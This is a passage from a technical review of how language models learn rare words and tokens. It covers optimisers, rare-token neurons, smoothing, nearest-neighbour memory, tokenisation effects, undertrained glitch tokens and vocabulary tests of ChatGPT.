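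Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested the explanation by switching off parts of the gradient. They trained a six-layer model on WikiText-103 and counted the rarest 20% of its tokens as rare. For each rare token, they separated the pull from two kinds of push: those from contexts where the correct token was another rare one, and those from all other contexts. They reported perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. Converted to nats, the losses were:

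| Training of rare tokens' vectors | Frequent tokens | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.81 | 5.41 | 6.70 | 3.03 |
| None (vectors stay at their starting values) | 2.80 | 5.45 | 8.01 | 3.03 |
| No pushes from contexts of other rare tokens | 2.81 | 5.39 | 6.47 | 3.03 |

Leaving the rare vectors untrained made predictions of rare tokens much worse, so the model does learn something from the few pulls. Removing the pushes from contexts of other rare tokens made little difference. The pushes from all other contexts raised perplexity on rare tokens almost tenfold, which adds about 2.3 nats to the loss.

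Yu and colleagues then designed a method that weakens the pushes on a token according to how rarely it has appeared recently. In their main comparison, the loss on rare tokens fell from 6.08 to 4.32 nats, so the model gave these tokens nearly six times as much probability when they were correct. The loss on frequent tokens rose by less than 0.01 nats.

The overall loss was 2.74 nats with either method because rare tokens make up so little of the text that even a large improvement on them hardly changes the average. However, WikiText-103 has only about 100 million words, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pushes harm a rare token that has thousands of examples.

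### Why does the optimiser matter?

An optimiser turns gradients into changes to the model's parameters. The simplest one, gradient descent, multiplies every gradient by the same step size. Developers of large language models mostly use Adam or something similar, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately.

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 separately with gradient descent and Adam. They sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups that each made up about a tenth of the text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the groups of infrequent tokens, while Adam made progress on all ten groups.

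They explain the difference with a toy problem. Each token *k* has a single parameter *w*ₖ, whose best value is zero, and a loss of ½*w*ₖ². The overall loss weights each token's loss by its frequency πₖ. A step of gradient descent with step size α then multiplies *w*ₖ by (1 − απₖ). With a step size of 1, a token that makes up 10% of the text has less than 0.003% of its original error left after 100 steps. A token that makes up 0.01% still has 99%. A much larger step size would help the rare token but make the common token's parameter overshoot.

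Adam avoids this by dividing each step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. A rare token's gradients are small on average, but Adam divides them by a small number, so the token's frequency largely cancels out. For a slightly more realistic problem, Kunstner and colleagues proved that under gradient descent a token's loss after time *t* is proportional to 1/(πₖ*t*), where πₖ is the token's frequency. A token ten times rarer takes ten times as long to reach the same loss. With a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, the time doesn't depend on frequency.

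Several experiments support this explanation. A model that classified handwritten digits learned well with either optimiser until the researchers added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, which made up half of the data. Gradient descent then made almost no progress on the new classes, so the effect isn't limited to language. The effect also appeared when every step used the entire dataset, so rare tokens aren't learned more slowly just because most batches don't contain them. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved gradient descent's results.

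Kunstner and colleagues use "infrequent" loosely. If 50,000 tokens followed Zipf's law exactly, all but the 170 most common would together make up half of the text, and many of those would occur far more than once per million tokens. They also don't claim that frequency is the only reason Adam works better than gradient descent. Their results mean that training with Adam, the usual method for large models, already removes one obstacle to learning rare tokens. Adam can make better use of five examples than gradient descent does, but it can't supply the information that more examples would provide.

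### In what order do models learn words?

If frequency controls how fast a model learns a word, the model should learn common words first. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) tracked how several models, including BERT and GPT-2, learned more than 600 words during training. The words came from a checklist used to record young children's vocabulary, so the researchers could compare the models with children learning the same words.

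Word frequency affected the models far more than the children. A child can learn the word for something they see and handle every day even if adults seldom say the word, while these models had only text. A word's concreteness, length and part of speech also affected models and children differently. Both were slower to learn words that tended to appear in long utterances.

The models also went through similar stages. At first they predicted each token roughly according to its overall frequency, whatever the context. They then moved towards the frequencies of word pairs, and later used more of the context. The first stage is expected, because early in training the gradient mainly lowers each token's probability to its frequency.

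The exact order in which a model learns words depends on how researchers decide that it has learned one. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) compares several measures on the same model. Most put words such as *can*, *this* and *have* first and words such as *clock*, *toy* and *egg* last. But one puts *truck*, *rock* and *knife* among the first ten, while another puts *rock* and *knife* among the last ten. Few words on a checklist for young children are rare, so these studies describe how frequency affects learning in general but provide little evidence about rare words like *recondite*.

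### Are there neurons for rare tokens?

Other researchers have looked inside trained models for parts that deal with word frequency. A neuron is a single number that one of a model's layers computes for each token. Researchers find out what a neuron does by replacing its value with its average and measuring how the model's predictions change.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia 410M, a small open model whose training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurred. They found neurons in the last layer that raise or lower every token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves the whole prediction closer to the plain token frequencies or further from them. The model's predictions were closest to those frequencies when it was least certain. This is sensible because frequency is the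 best guide when the context gives no help.

One of these neurons brought the predictions closer to the token frequencies in an unexpected way, by making rare tokens more probable and common tokens less probable. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur, and that this neuron partly corrects the error. They also found neurons that respond to token frequency in two other small models.

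Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, looked for neurons that affect rare tokens. They tested the neurons in the last layer one at a time on English words from the less frequent half of the token list. In Pythia 410M, 1.7% of the neurons had an unusually large effect, about another 11% had a moderate effect that declined steadily from one neuron to the next, and the rest had very little effect. The most influential group emerged gradually during training.

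The paper describes these neurons as a coordinated group that tends to be active together, but the evidence for this is weak. Their activity patterns have an average similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen neurons. However, the paper's more detailed results for five models show correlations of only 0.004 to 0.052, and in GPT-2 Large these neurons were no more correlated than random ones. Similarity and correlation are different measures, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

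Four months later, the same researchers asked whether such neurons form a separate module. In *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), they excluded the very rarest tokens because their behavior was erratic, and counted the next 15% as rare. About 1% of the last layer's neurons had an unusually large effect on these rare tokens, and the researchers found no such group for the other tokens. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) describes the rare-token neurons as supplementing those that are enough for common tokens.

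The models had no special route for sending rare tokens to these neurons. Attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens, behaved almost identically for rare and common tokens, with a correlation of 0.89. Removing any one attention head, a component of this mechanism, had about the same effect as removing a random one.

The researchers also concluded that the neurons don't form clusters, but the evidence for this is less clear. On a measure of clustering, the rare-token neurons scored 0.27 to 0.39 in five models, while random neurons scored 0.15 to 0.19. The difference was statistically significant in only one model, but the neurons may form loose clusters that the tests were too weak to confirm.

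Some of these neurons may be the same kind that Stolfo and colleagues found. A neuron that shifts every token's score according to the token's frequency would have a large effect on rare tokens without being devoted to them. Both lines of research used small models and measured only prediction, so they don't show whether these neurons matter for knowing what a rare word means.

### Can similar words share their examples?

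If rare tokens are learned badly because they get too few of the training updates that raise a token's probability, giving them a share of other tokens' updates should help. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a small model trained on about 10 million words.

In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The method keeps part of the target for the correct token and divides the rest among tokens with a similar grammatical role. It measures similarity by how often each token occurs as a noun, a verb and so on. The update from the derivation above becomes (*p*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)**h**, where *t*ᵢ is the token's share of the target. A rare verb has a small target wherever the correct token is a verb. If the model assigns the rare verb a probability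 below that target, the verb's vector moves towards the context instead of away from it.

The researchers measured the effect with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs. One pair contrasts the acceptable sentence "Grace's piano teachers are known" with the unacceptable "Grace's piano teachers are replied". The acceptable sentence has the more common word, so a model could choose correctly by frequency alone. In other pairs, the unacceptable sentence has the more common word. The researchers defined a model's frequency bias as its accuracy on the third of the pairs where frequency helped most, minus its accuracy on the third where frequency was most misleading. Three standard model designs, trained on the same small corpus, had a bias of up to 13.7 percentage points.

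They also compared their method with ordinary label smoothing, which divides part of the target equally among all tokens regardless of grammar. The last column is the average similarity between the model's internal representations of different words, where 100 means they all point in the same direction.

| Training method | Frequency bias (points) | Accuracy on BLiMP | Similarity of representations |
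|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.8 | 71.4% | 51.3 |
| Equal shares, 20% of the target | 5.5 | 73.2% | 40.2 |
| Equal shares, 50% | 2.7 | 73.0% | 40.3 |
| Grammatical shares, 20% | 2.9 | 73.2% | 39.7 |
| Grammatical shares, 50% | −0.2 | 72.1% | 33.8 |

Sharing by grammatical role removed almost all of the bias, which supports the training-frequency account. But equal shares achieved about 70% of that reduction, so most of the benefit came from weakening the pushes on all incorrect tokens, and the rest came from giving rare tokens the right kind of example. When the researchers gradually reduced the grammatical shares to zero during training, much of the bias returned, leaving the final models with a bias of 5.2 to 7.4 points.

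Representations became less similar as the bias fell, which is consistent with the work on representation degeneration but doesn't prove that one causes the other. Diehl Martinez and colleagues note that other researchers attribute the similarity to how attention works, and that reducing the similarity doesn't always improve a model's understanding.

The experiment is also weak evidence about truly rare words. The frequencies for the example pair correspond to about 4,200 occurrences of "known" and 490 of "replied" in the training text. In a corpus of 10 million words, 490 occurrences give a Zipf value of about 4.7, far above the usual cutoff of 3 for rare words. In a test of grammar, the method reduced a preference for common words over somewhat less common ones. On the sentence-comparison test MNLI, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 67.2% with the strongest grammatical sharing.

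### Does a memory of past examples help?

Another possible remedy is to store the examples, so that the model doesn't have to keep them in its parameters. A nearest-neighbor language model, or kNN-LM, does this with a large table. For every position in a collection of text, the table records the hidden state and the token that came next. To make a prediction, the system finds the stored hidden states closest to the current one and checks which tokens followed them. It turns these into a second set of probabilities, giving more weight to closer matches, and mixes them with the model's own:

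*p* = λ*p*(memory) + (1 − λ)*p*(model)

Researchers had expected this to help most with rare tokens, because the table stores even a single example exactly. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025), Nishida, Morishita and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and a table built from about 117 million tokens of Wikipedia. They chose test articles with many rare tokens and set λ to 0.25.

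The memory reduced the overall loss from 2.85 to 2.75 nats. Yet for tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the table, the memory on average gave the correct token less probability than the model did by itself. Four of the tokens show the pattern:

| Token | Occurrences in the table | Average probability from the memory | Average probability from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.137 | 0.518 |
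| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 |

The main reason was that the search often failed to find the right token. When the system retrieved 1,024 neighbors, they included the correct token less than half the time if it occurred fewer than 10 times in the table, but nearly every time if it occurred at least 100,000 times. The stored hidden states for a rare token were scattered, and the closest neighbor of each usually belonged to a different token. Compressing the table to save space also distorted the entries of rare tokens more than those of common tokens.

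The table contained all five contexts of *intoxicated*, so forgetting can't explain the failure. A new sentence about intoxicated honey bees may not resemble any of the five. This fits the view that rare words are hard because a few examples cover few of the contexts in which a word can appear. It also shows that searching a memory depends on the quality of the hidden states used for the search, which come from the same model. The copying method that Merity and colleagues tested helped with rare words, but its task was easier because a rare name that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon.

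The comparison somewhat favors GPT-2 XL, which was trained on a much larger body of web text, where *intoxicated* would have appeared far more than five times. The results are also averages of probability, not of surprisal, and Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ. With λ at 0.25, the mixed probability is always at least three quarters of the model's own, so the memory can add at most 0.29 nats to a token's surprisal. When the model gives the correct token almost no probability and the memory retrieves it, the surprisal can fall by several nats. A few such drops could outweigh many small increases, so the memory might reduce the average surprisal of rare tokens even though it usually gives them less probability than the model does.

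## Does it matter that rare words are split into pieces?

The rare-word problem has two proposed causes, a shortage of examples and fragmentation. The fragmentation hypothesis is that a model understands a word less well when the tokenizer splits it into several tokens. Each piece has the same embedding in every word that contains it, so the model must use the neighboring pieces to identify the word. The opposing view is that splitting helps with rare words, because the pieces are common and the model can apply what it has learned about them from other words.

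Splitting a rare word can help or mislead a model, depending on how well the pieces reflect the word's meaning. Suppose a tokeniser cuts *unbribable* into un, brib and able. Even if the word never occurred in training, *brib* occurred in *bribing* and *bribery*, and *un-* and *-able* occurred together in *unbreakable* and *unbearable*, so the three pieces nearly define the word. Now suppose the tokeniser cuts *restive* into rest and ive. Going by the pieces, a restive horse would be calm, but it is restless and hard to control. Only sentences that contain *restive* can correct the mistake, and there are few of them.

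Keeping a word whole has a disadvantage too. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, point out that *pl* and *ay* mean nothing separately, so a model benefits from having *play* as one token. But if *plays* is also a single token, nothing in the two tokens shows that they are forms of the same word.

### What happens when the token list grows?

Kim tested what happens when a tokeniser splits fewer words. Every run used the same small model design, with 85 million parameters excluding embeddings, and the same 40 billion characters of web text. Only the token list changed, from 24,000 entries to 49,000, 98,000 and 196,000. With a longer list, the tokeniser splits rare words into fewer pieces or keeps them whole, but each of those tokens is rarer. The tokenisation of common words hardly changes, because even the shortest list keeps nearly all of them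 whole.

Kim added up the losses of each split word's pieces to compare the same words across lists. The table gives the average loss in nats with lists of 24,000 and 196,000 tokens, for the main experiment and two variations.

| Experiment | 2,500 most common words | 20,000 rarest words | All text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main (85 million parameters) | 4.074 → 3.977 | 11.183 → 13.399 | 3.179 → 3.136 |
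| Several times as much text | 3.845 → 3.742 | 10.199 → 11.787 | 2.991 → 2.941 |
| Larger model (450 million) | 3.770 → 3.675 | 9.694 → 12.762 | 2.989 → 2.888 |

In the main experiment, the loss on the rarest words rose by 2.2 nats with the longest list, so the model gave them about a ninth as much probability as before. If rare words were hard to predict because they are split, their loss should have fallen. More training text lowered the loss on these words by 1.6 nats with the long list and by 1.0 with the shorter one. This fits the view that rare words with their own tokens had too few training examples.

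The total loss could still fall because it weights each word by how often it occurs. The 2,500 most common words make up about three quarters of the text, so reducing their loss by 0.097 nats would lower the total by 0.073. If the rarest 20,000 words made up one word in a thousand, increasing their loss by 2.216 nats would raise the total by only 0.002.

The actual decrease was 0.043 nats, somewhat less than this estimate. Words of medium frequency may also have become harder to predict. The average for common words also seems to count each of the 2,500 words equally, while the total counts "the" every time it occurs. That would explain why the table shows a higher loss for common words than for the text as a whole.

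Models can also score higher on standard tests by handling common words better, even if they handle rare words worse. The 2,500 most common words make up 72% to 78% of the text in the four tests that Kim examined, so such tests would barely show any harm to rare words. Average accuracy on them rose from 54.7% with a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens to 55.4% with 49,000.

The longer lists also made the models bigger, because every token needs an input embedding and an output vector. The model had 122 million parameters with the shortest list and nearly 390 million with the longest. Kim also trained a model with a 49,000-token list and narrower layers, which brought its total down to 124 million. Its loss was 3.563 nats, much worse than the 24,000-token model's 3.179. The longer list therefore helped when the rest of the model stayed the same size, but not when the rest was shrunk to compensate.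 Enlarging the rest of the model, by contrast, improved the prediction of common words without making rare ones harder to predict.

A list can also grow without taking in more rare words. Kim points to SuperBPE, a tokeniser that eventually starts joining tokens across spaces, so its later entries tend to be common phrases. With a list of 200,000 tokens, a model using SuperBPE averaged 43.8% on a set of tests, compared with 39.8% for one using ordinary BPE.

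### Does a higher loss mean poorer understanding?

Splitting rare words into pieces does not matter by itself, because a word's probability can fall for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Suppose a longer token list led a model to divide the probability of every rare word by nine in every context and give the difference to common words. The loss on each rare word would rise by 2.2 nats, but after "The band played a slow", *dirge* would still be more likely than *gasconade* by the same ratio as before.

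Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that shift every token's score according to its frequency, and these could produce roughly this kind of change. Kim's results don't show how much of the increase came from a general shift and how much came from confusing one rare word with another. Only confusion between rare words would suggest that the model had learned less about them.

Models without weight tying use different parameters to predict a word and to read it. The loss for predicting *dirge* depends directly on its output vector, but a model asked what a dirge is starts from the word's input embedding.

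### Strings just inside and just outside the list

Kim changed the whole list of tokens at once. Lesci and colleagues asked, more narrowly, how much more probable a string becomes when it has its own token.

Comparing strings in the tokenizer's vocabulary with strings outside it would not have isolated the effect of splitting, because BPE selects the more common strings. Comparing the whole and split forms of one word in the same model would not have worked either, because the model had seen only one form in training. Training a second model for every string would have taken far too much compute.

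Instead, they used regression discontinuity, a method that economists often use to study arbitrary cutoffs. If the developer stops BPE at 32,000 tokens, the strings it would have added next are almost as common as the last ones it did add, but the tokeniser splits them. The method has three steps:

1. Run BPE past the cutoff to find out which strings just missed the list.
2. Train a model with the ordinary list. For each string near the cutoff, average its log-probability over the places where it occurs, adding up the pieces if the tokeniser splits it.
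3. Fit a line through these averages in order of rank, allowing it to jump at the cutoff. The size of the jump is the estimated effect of having a token.

In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the list had an average log-probability of −7.72, and strings just outside had −10.60. The difference of 2.88 nats means splitting made a string about 17 times less probable. The probabilities of split strings also varied more across contexts. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

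Lesci and colleagues proved that the effect would be zero in a perfect model, since the probability of a text shouldn't depend on how the tokeniser splits it. In an untrained model the effect is very large. If all 32,000 tokens are equally probable, each additional token lowers the text's log-probability by ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats. In the small model, the effect dropped sharply during the first 2,000 training steps, then slowly grew again until training ended at 50,000 steps, even though the model's predictions improved overall.

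This is good evidence for the fragmentation hypothesis as it applies to prediction. It seems to contradict Kim's results, probably because the two studies concern words of different frequency. By Zipf's law, the 32,000th most common word has a Zipf value of about 3.2, just above the usual cutoff for rare words. A string that common may appear often enough in training for a model to learn its token well. Kim's rarest 20,000 words are presumably much rarer, so the shortage of examples could outweigh the benefit of keeping those words whole.

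Neither study shows the frequency at which the balance changes. Lesci and colleagues also tried a list of 128,000 tokens, where strings near the cutoff should be about four times rarer, and found an effect of similar size.

### A rare string with its own token

The shortage of examples is worst for undertrained tokens, which rarely appeared in the training data. In 2023, Cooper and Watkins described the best-known cases in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. While sorting a model's embeddings into clusters, they kept finding the same strange tokens near the center, including SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan and cloneembedreportprint. These tokens caused odd failures in GPT-2 and GPT-3. For many of them, GPT-3 gave different replies to the same prompt, even at a setting that should always produce the same reply.

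In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, they asked three models to repeat 85 of these tokens, along with 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits:

| Model | Anomalous tokens | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The nonsense strings had probably never occurred in training, yet the models repeated them almost as well as ordinary words, or better. The tokeniser had no single token for these strings, so it split them into short pieces that the models had seen many times. Rarity did less harm when a string was split this way than when it had its own token.

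A comment on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* gives a likely explanation. In a model without weight tying, the input embedding of a token that never occurs stays untrained, so the later layers can't interpret it. Training also adjusts the token's output vector only in ways that make the token less likely, so the model almost never produces it, even when asked to repeat it.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used these effects to find undertrained tokens without access to the training text. Their method depends on whether the model ties its embeddings:

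- Without weight tying, they rank tokens by the size of their input embeddings. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step. An embedding that gets no training signal shrinks towards zero or stays at its small starting value.
- With weight tying, they start from tokens that are known to be unused, such as placeholders, and average their output vectors to get a reference **u**. They then calculate 1 − (**w**·**u**)/(‖**w**‖‖**u**‖) for every token's vector **w**. A value near zero means that the token's vector points the same way as those of the unused tokens.

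They then prompt the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens. A token counts as undertrained if its probability stays below 1% with every prompt. They checked the method on OLMo, an open model with public token counts, where the suspicious 2% contained 175 of the 191 tokens that failed the repetition test. Results for six models were:

| Model | Tokens on the list | Confirmed undertrained |
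|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 |

Undertrained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a model's token list. Longer lists tended to have more, but it also mattered how closely the text used to build the tokeniser matched the text used to train the model. GPT-J reused GPT-2's tokeniser with different training text and had three times as many undertrained tokens as GPT-2 XL. GPT-NeoX used the same collection of text for both its tokeniser and its training, and had almost none.

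A single document can be enough to add a string to a model's token vocabulary, because BPE counts every occurrence, even if they all come from the same file. Land and Bartolo found that the programming model StarCoder2 has a token for "Ostschwizertütsch", which refers to a Swiss German dialect, and traced it to one file of solutions for a word game.

### Undertrained tokens in recent models

Tokens of this kind still caused errors in 2025. In January, Willison (2025) linked to an exploration of DeepSeek-V3 and R1, then two leading Chinese models. When asked to repeat the token Nameeee, the models treated it as an emoji or a mathematical expression.

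Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, to look for such tokens in GPT-5, which has the same tokeniser. About 936 of the tokeniser's roughly 200,000 tokens had very small embeddings and probably never occurred in training. Nearly all were reserved for special purposes, and most of the rest were single bytes, so ordinary users would seldom encounter them.

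Other tokens had apparently occurred a few times in the training data. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it gave a Malayalam word for "people". The model seems to have learned roughly what the token meant without learning to reproduce it. Finke also asked models to translate Chinese tokens that looked like spam from gambling and adult websites. Claude 4 always answered correctly, so the strings were not too obscure for a language model to know, but the OpenAI models failed to recognise many of them.

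*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token on the lists of ten open models. A token failed if the model couldn't repeat it, spell it or count its characters. In Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, 29,451 of 248,320 tokens failed, or 11.9%. A model can know a common word well and still miscount its letters, because a token doesn't show its spelling, so the tokens that failed weren't necessarily all undertrained. The model failed to repeat 16,884 tokens, or 6.8%. That share is still much higher than Land and Bartolo's, but their stricter test counted only tokens to which the model gave almost no probability.

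Tang and colleagues then tried splitting the failing tokens. In one example, a model described "fort awesome", written as two words, as an icon library, but described the single token fortawesome as a game about building forts. Removing such tokens from the tokeniser had side effects, because BPE needs some of them to build longer words. Without the token rastructure, the tokeniser cut *Infrastructure* into three pieces, and the model failed on the word, which it had handled correctly when whole.

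In Qwen3.8-27B, removing all the failing tokens fixed about 12,000 of them but caused about 14,000 others to fail. Splitting each failing token only where it appeared in the input avoided the side effects. The results depended on how they split it:

| Way of splitting a failing token | Failing tokens fixed |
|---|---|
| The two tokens that BPE had joined | 41.9% |
| Single characters or bytes | 51.3% |
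| The best split found by a search | 87.5% |

Part of the improvement is unrelated to undertraining, because shorter pieces make spelling and counting easier. But the search also raised average accuracy across five models from 43.7% to 69.3% on questions about names that contained failing tokens. Keeping these strings whole caused errors that splitting them reduced, which is the opposite of what the fragmentation hypothesis predicts.

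There is much less evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Tang and colleagues cite one report each for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The GPT-6 report is a user's complaint about endless repetition, which can have causes other than undertrained tokens. The Claude report, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes strange replies to the message "see the below" followed by a dash. Its author concluded that Claude was completing what looked like an unfinished prompt. The message contains only common words, so it isn't an example of an undertrained token.

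### Do models that read bytes do better?

A model can avoid both fragmentation and undertrained words by reading text as bytes, of which there are only 256. Each English letter is one byte, so *recondite* becomes nine tokens, all extremely common. But the text becomes several times longer, which takes more computation. Designs such as the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net reduce this computation by grouping bytes into longer chunks inside the model.

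Reading bytes should help most with spelling. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) compared a byte-level model called AU-Net 2 with a BPE model of 7.5 billion parameters. The test asked them to spell words, to turn spelled-out letters back into words, and to edit either the words of a sentence or the letters of a word:

| Task | Words: BPE | Words: bytes | Letters: BPE | Letters: bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
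| Spell | | | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Reassemble from letters | | | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| Check if present (chance is 50%) | 69.9% | 61.3% | 66.7% | 59.8% |
| Delete | 29.6% | 20.6% | 16.4% | 22.3% |
| Insert | 15.9% | 6.5% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Substitute | 37.5% | 21.2% | 7.6% | 12.3% |
| Swap | 5.5% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The byte-level model did better on five of the seven letter tasks, while the BPE model did better on every word task. The byte-level model's advantage in spelling was fairly small because the BPE model had also learned to spell most words. Both models were poor at editing letters, and the byte-level model was worse than the BPE model at checking whether a word contained a given letter, although it could read every letter directly.

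*TokSuite* (2025), which compares models with different tokenisers, found that typing errors tended to disrupt models with whole-word tokens more easily. One wrong letter can turn a familiar token into several unfamiliar pieces. Models with smaller tokens were more stable because the same error usually changes only part of the sequence, and in a byte-level model it changes a single byte.

None of these tests measures whether a model knows what a rare word means, and there is little reason to expect bytes to solve that problem. A byte-level model gets plenty of training on the letters in *recondite*, but it still has to learn the word's meaning from the same few sentences. Byte-level models also consistently struggle to match models with ordinary tokenisers in training efficiency and test performance, according to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*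 (2026).

### How much of the gap can tokenisation explain?

Splitting probably plays only a small part in how well models predict rare words. In Kim's main experiment, the loss on the rarest words was 7.1 nats higher than on the most common words when the token list was short. The gap grew to 9.4 nats when the list was long and fewer words were split. Much of this gap isn't error, because rare words are improbable and even a perfect model would have a higher loss on them.

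The effect that Lesci and colleagues measured added about 1 nat to the loss on split words in their largest model, less than half of the 2.3 nats that each step down the Zipf scale adds from frequency alone. That model was far smaller than those behind current chatbots, where the effect might be smaller or larger.

The evidence on meaning is less direct. In BERT-like models, whole-word vocabularies improved answers about medium-frequency words, but accuracy still declined as words became rarer. More recent models seem to depend less on how a tokeniser splits the text. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) made Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct read Chinese one character at a time, although it had been trained on longer tokens. The model's scores fell by only about 3% on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. However, a Chinese character usually has a meaning of its own, unlike the *ult* in *ultramodern*, and most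 words in these tests were probably common.

When Singh and colleagues quantised models, the number of definitions a model lost had little correlation with its vocabulary size (0.12). Rare words also reduce accuracy on grammar even when sentences have the same number of tokens. These results suggest that splitting is at most a minor cause of errors with real words such as *pusillanimous*. A more direct test would be to train pairs of models that differ only in whether certain rare words have their own tokens, then ask each model to define those words.

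## Do today's models know what rare words mean?

Even small recent models can define most rare English words. The best evidence is the test by Singh and colleagues, in which models with about 3 billion parameters or more usually defined around 90% of 429 rare words correctly. Tests from 2023 and 2024 found many more mistakes, mostly in Spanish. None of these studies covers the strongest models of 2026, and the scores depend heavily on how researchers test word knowledge.

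### How do researchers test word knowledge?

The quickest test is to judge whether a string of letters is a real word. It includes invented words, such as *plound* and *ternace*, to catch people who say yes to everything. The usual score is the percentage of real words accepted minus the percentage of invented words accepted, so someone who always says yes gets zero. In *Establishing Vocabulary Tests as a Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Martínez, Conde and colleagues (2023) credit Meara and Buxton with introducing the format in 1987.

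Someone can correctly say that a word is real without knowing what it means. New Zealanders who don't speak Māori seem to know a great many Māori words, but *Assessing the size of non-Māori-speakers' active Māori lexicon* identified only 70 that they could define at above-average rates.

Multiple-choice questions test meaning directly. One gives the sentence "She performed her ablutions" and four options: she did her duties as a minister, washed, played a piece of music or exercised. Guessing gets a quarter of the answers right, and knowing roughly what topic a word belongs to can get many more. A program tested in 1997 measured only which words occur in similar texts and could not have written a definition of any of them. It still scored 64% on 80 synonym questions from TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged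 65%.

Asking for a definition leaves less room for guessing, but the answers are harder to mark. A program that looks for expected synonyms will reject some correct paraphrases. A correct definition may also cover only one of a word's senses, or come from a lucky guess based on the word's parts.

The last common test is to ask for a sentence containing the word. This can show whether someone knows how the word is used, if the marker checks the sense. But "He found the book recondite" is weak evidence that the writer knows what *recondite* means, because almost any adjective would fit.

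### How many words do people know?

*How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the average 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows 42,000 lemmas. A lemma is a word without its inflected forms, so *display* and *displayed* count once. The lowest 5% know about 27,000 and the highest 5% about 52,000. People learn another 6,000 or so between the ages of 20 and 60. "Knowing" a word here can mean no more than knowing that it exists.

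Stricter vocabulary tests give lower estimates of how many words people know. Brysbaert and colleagues reviewed two earlier studies that both counted base words from a large dictionary. The estimate was 17,200 when participants only had to indicate whether they knew each word, and 9,800 when others had to give a synonym or an explanation. The two groups may also have differed in how many words they knew.

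People learn these words from far less language than models do. Brysbaert and colleagues calculated that by the age of 20, someone who got all their language from conversation would have heard or spoken about 234 million words, and someone who read for 16 hours a day from birth would have read 2.1 billion. A word that occurs once in 4.6 million words, the median frequency in the test by Singh and colleagues, would appear about 50 times in the conversation, 460 times in the reading, and two million times in ten trillion words of training text. The count for conversation is probably too high, because conversation contains fewer rare words than print.

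### What did ChatGPT get wrong in 2023?

In *How Many Words Does ChatGPT Know?*, Martínez, Merino-Gómez and colleagues (2023) built a program called ChatWords to ask ChatGPT about long lists of words. They ran it on 91,168 words from the dictionary of the Real Academia Española, Spain's language academy. For each word, they asked GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, whether it knew the meaning, whether the word was correct, whether it was valid and whether it was in the academy's dictionary.

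The right answer to the last three questions was always yes. When asked whether it knew the meaning of each word, GPT-3.5 answered yes for about 80% of the words, but it answered yes to all four questions for only 35%. It labeled a few words correct but not valid. It did better on the 22,632 distinct words in *Don Quixote*, answering that it knew the meaning of about 90%. GPT-4 gave that answer for slightly fewer of those words but was more consistent, answering yes to all four questions for 71.4% of them, compared with 56.9% for GPT-3.5.

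These figures are weak evidence of vocabulary knowledge, because the lists contained no invented words and a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The researchers therefore also asked GPT-3.5 for the meanings of 100 randomly chosen words, and it got five wrong. For example, it defined *lavacaras*, which means a flatterer, as a basin for washing one's face. It seems to have based this definition on the word's parts, which mean "wash" and "faces". In a few informal trials with invented words, it defined *seglo* as "century", apparently confusing it with *siglo*.

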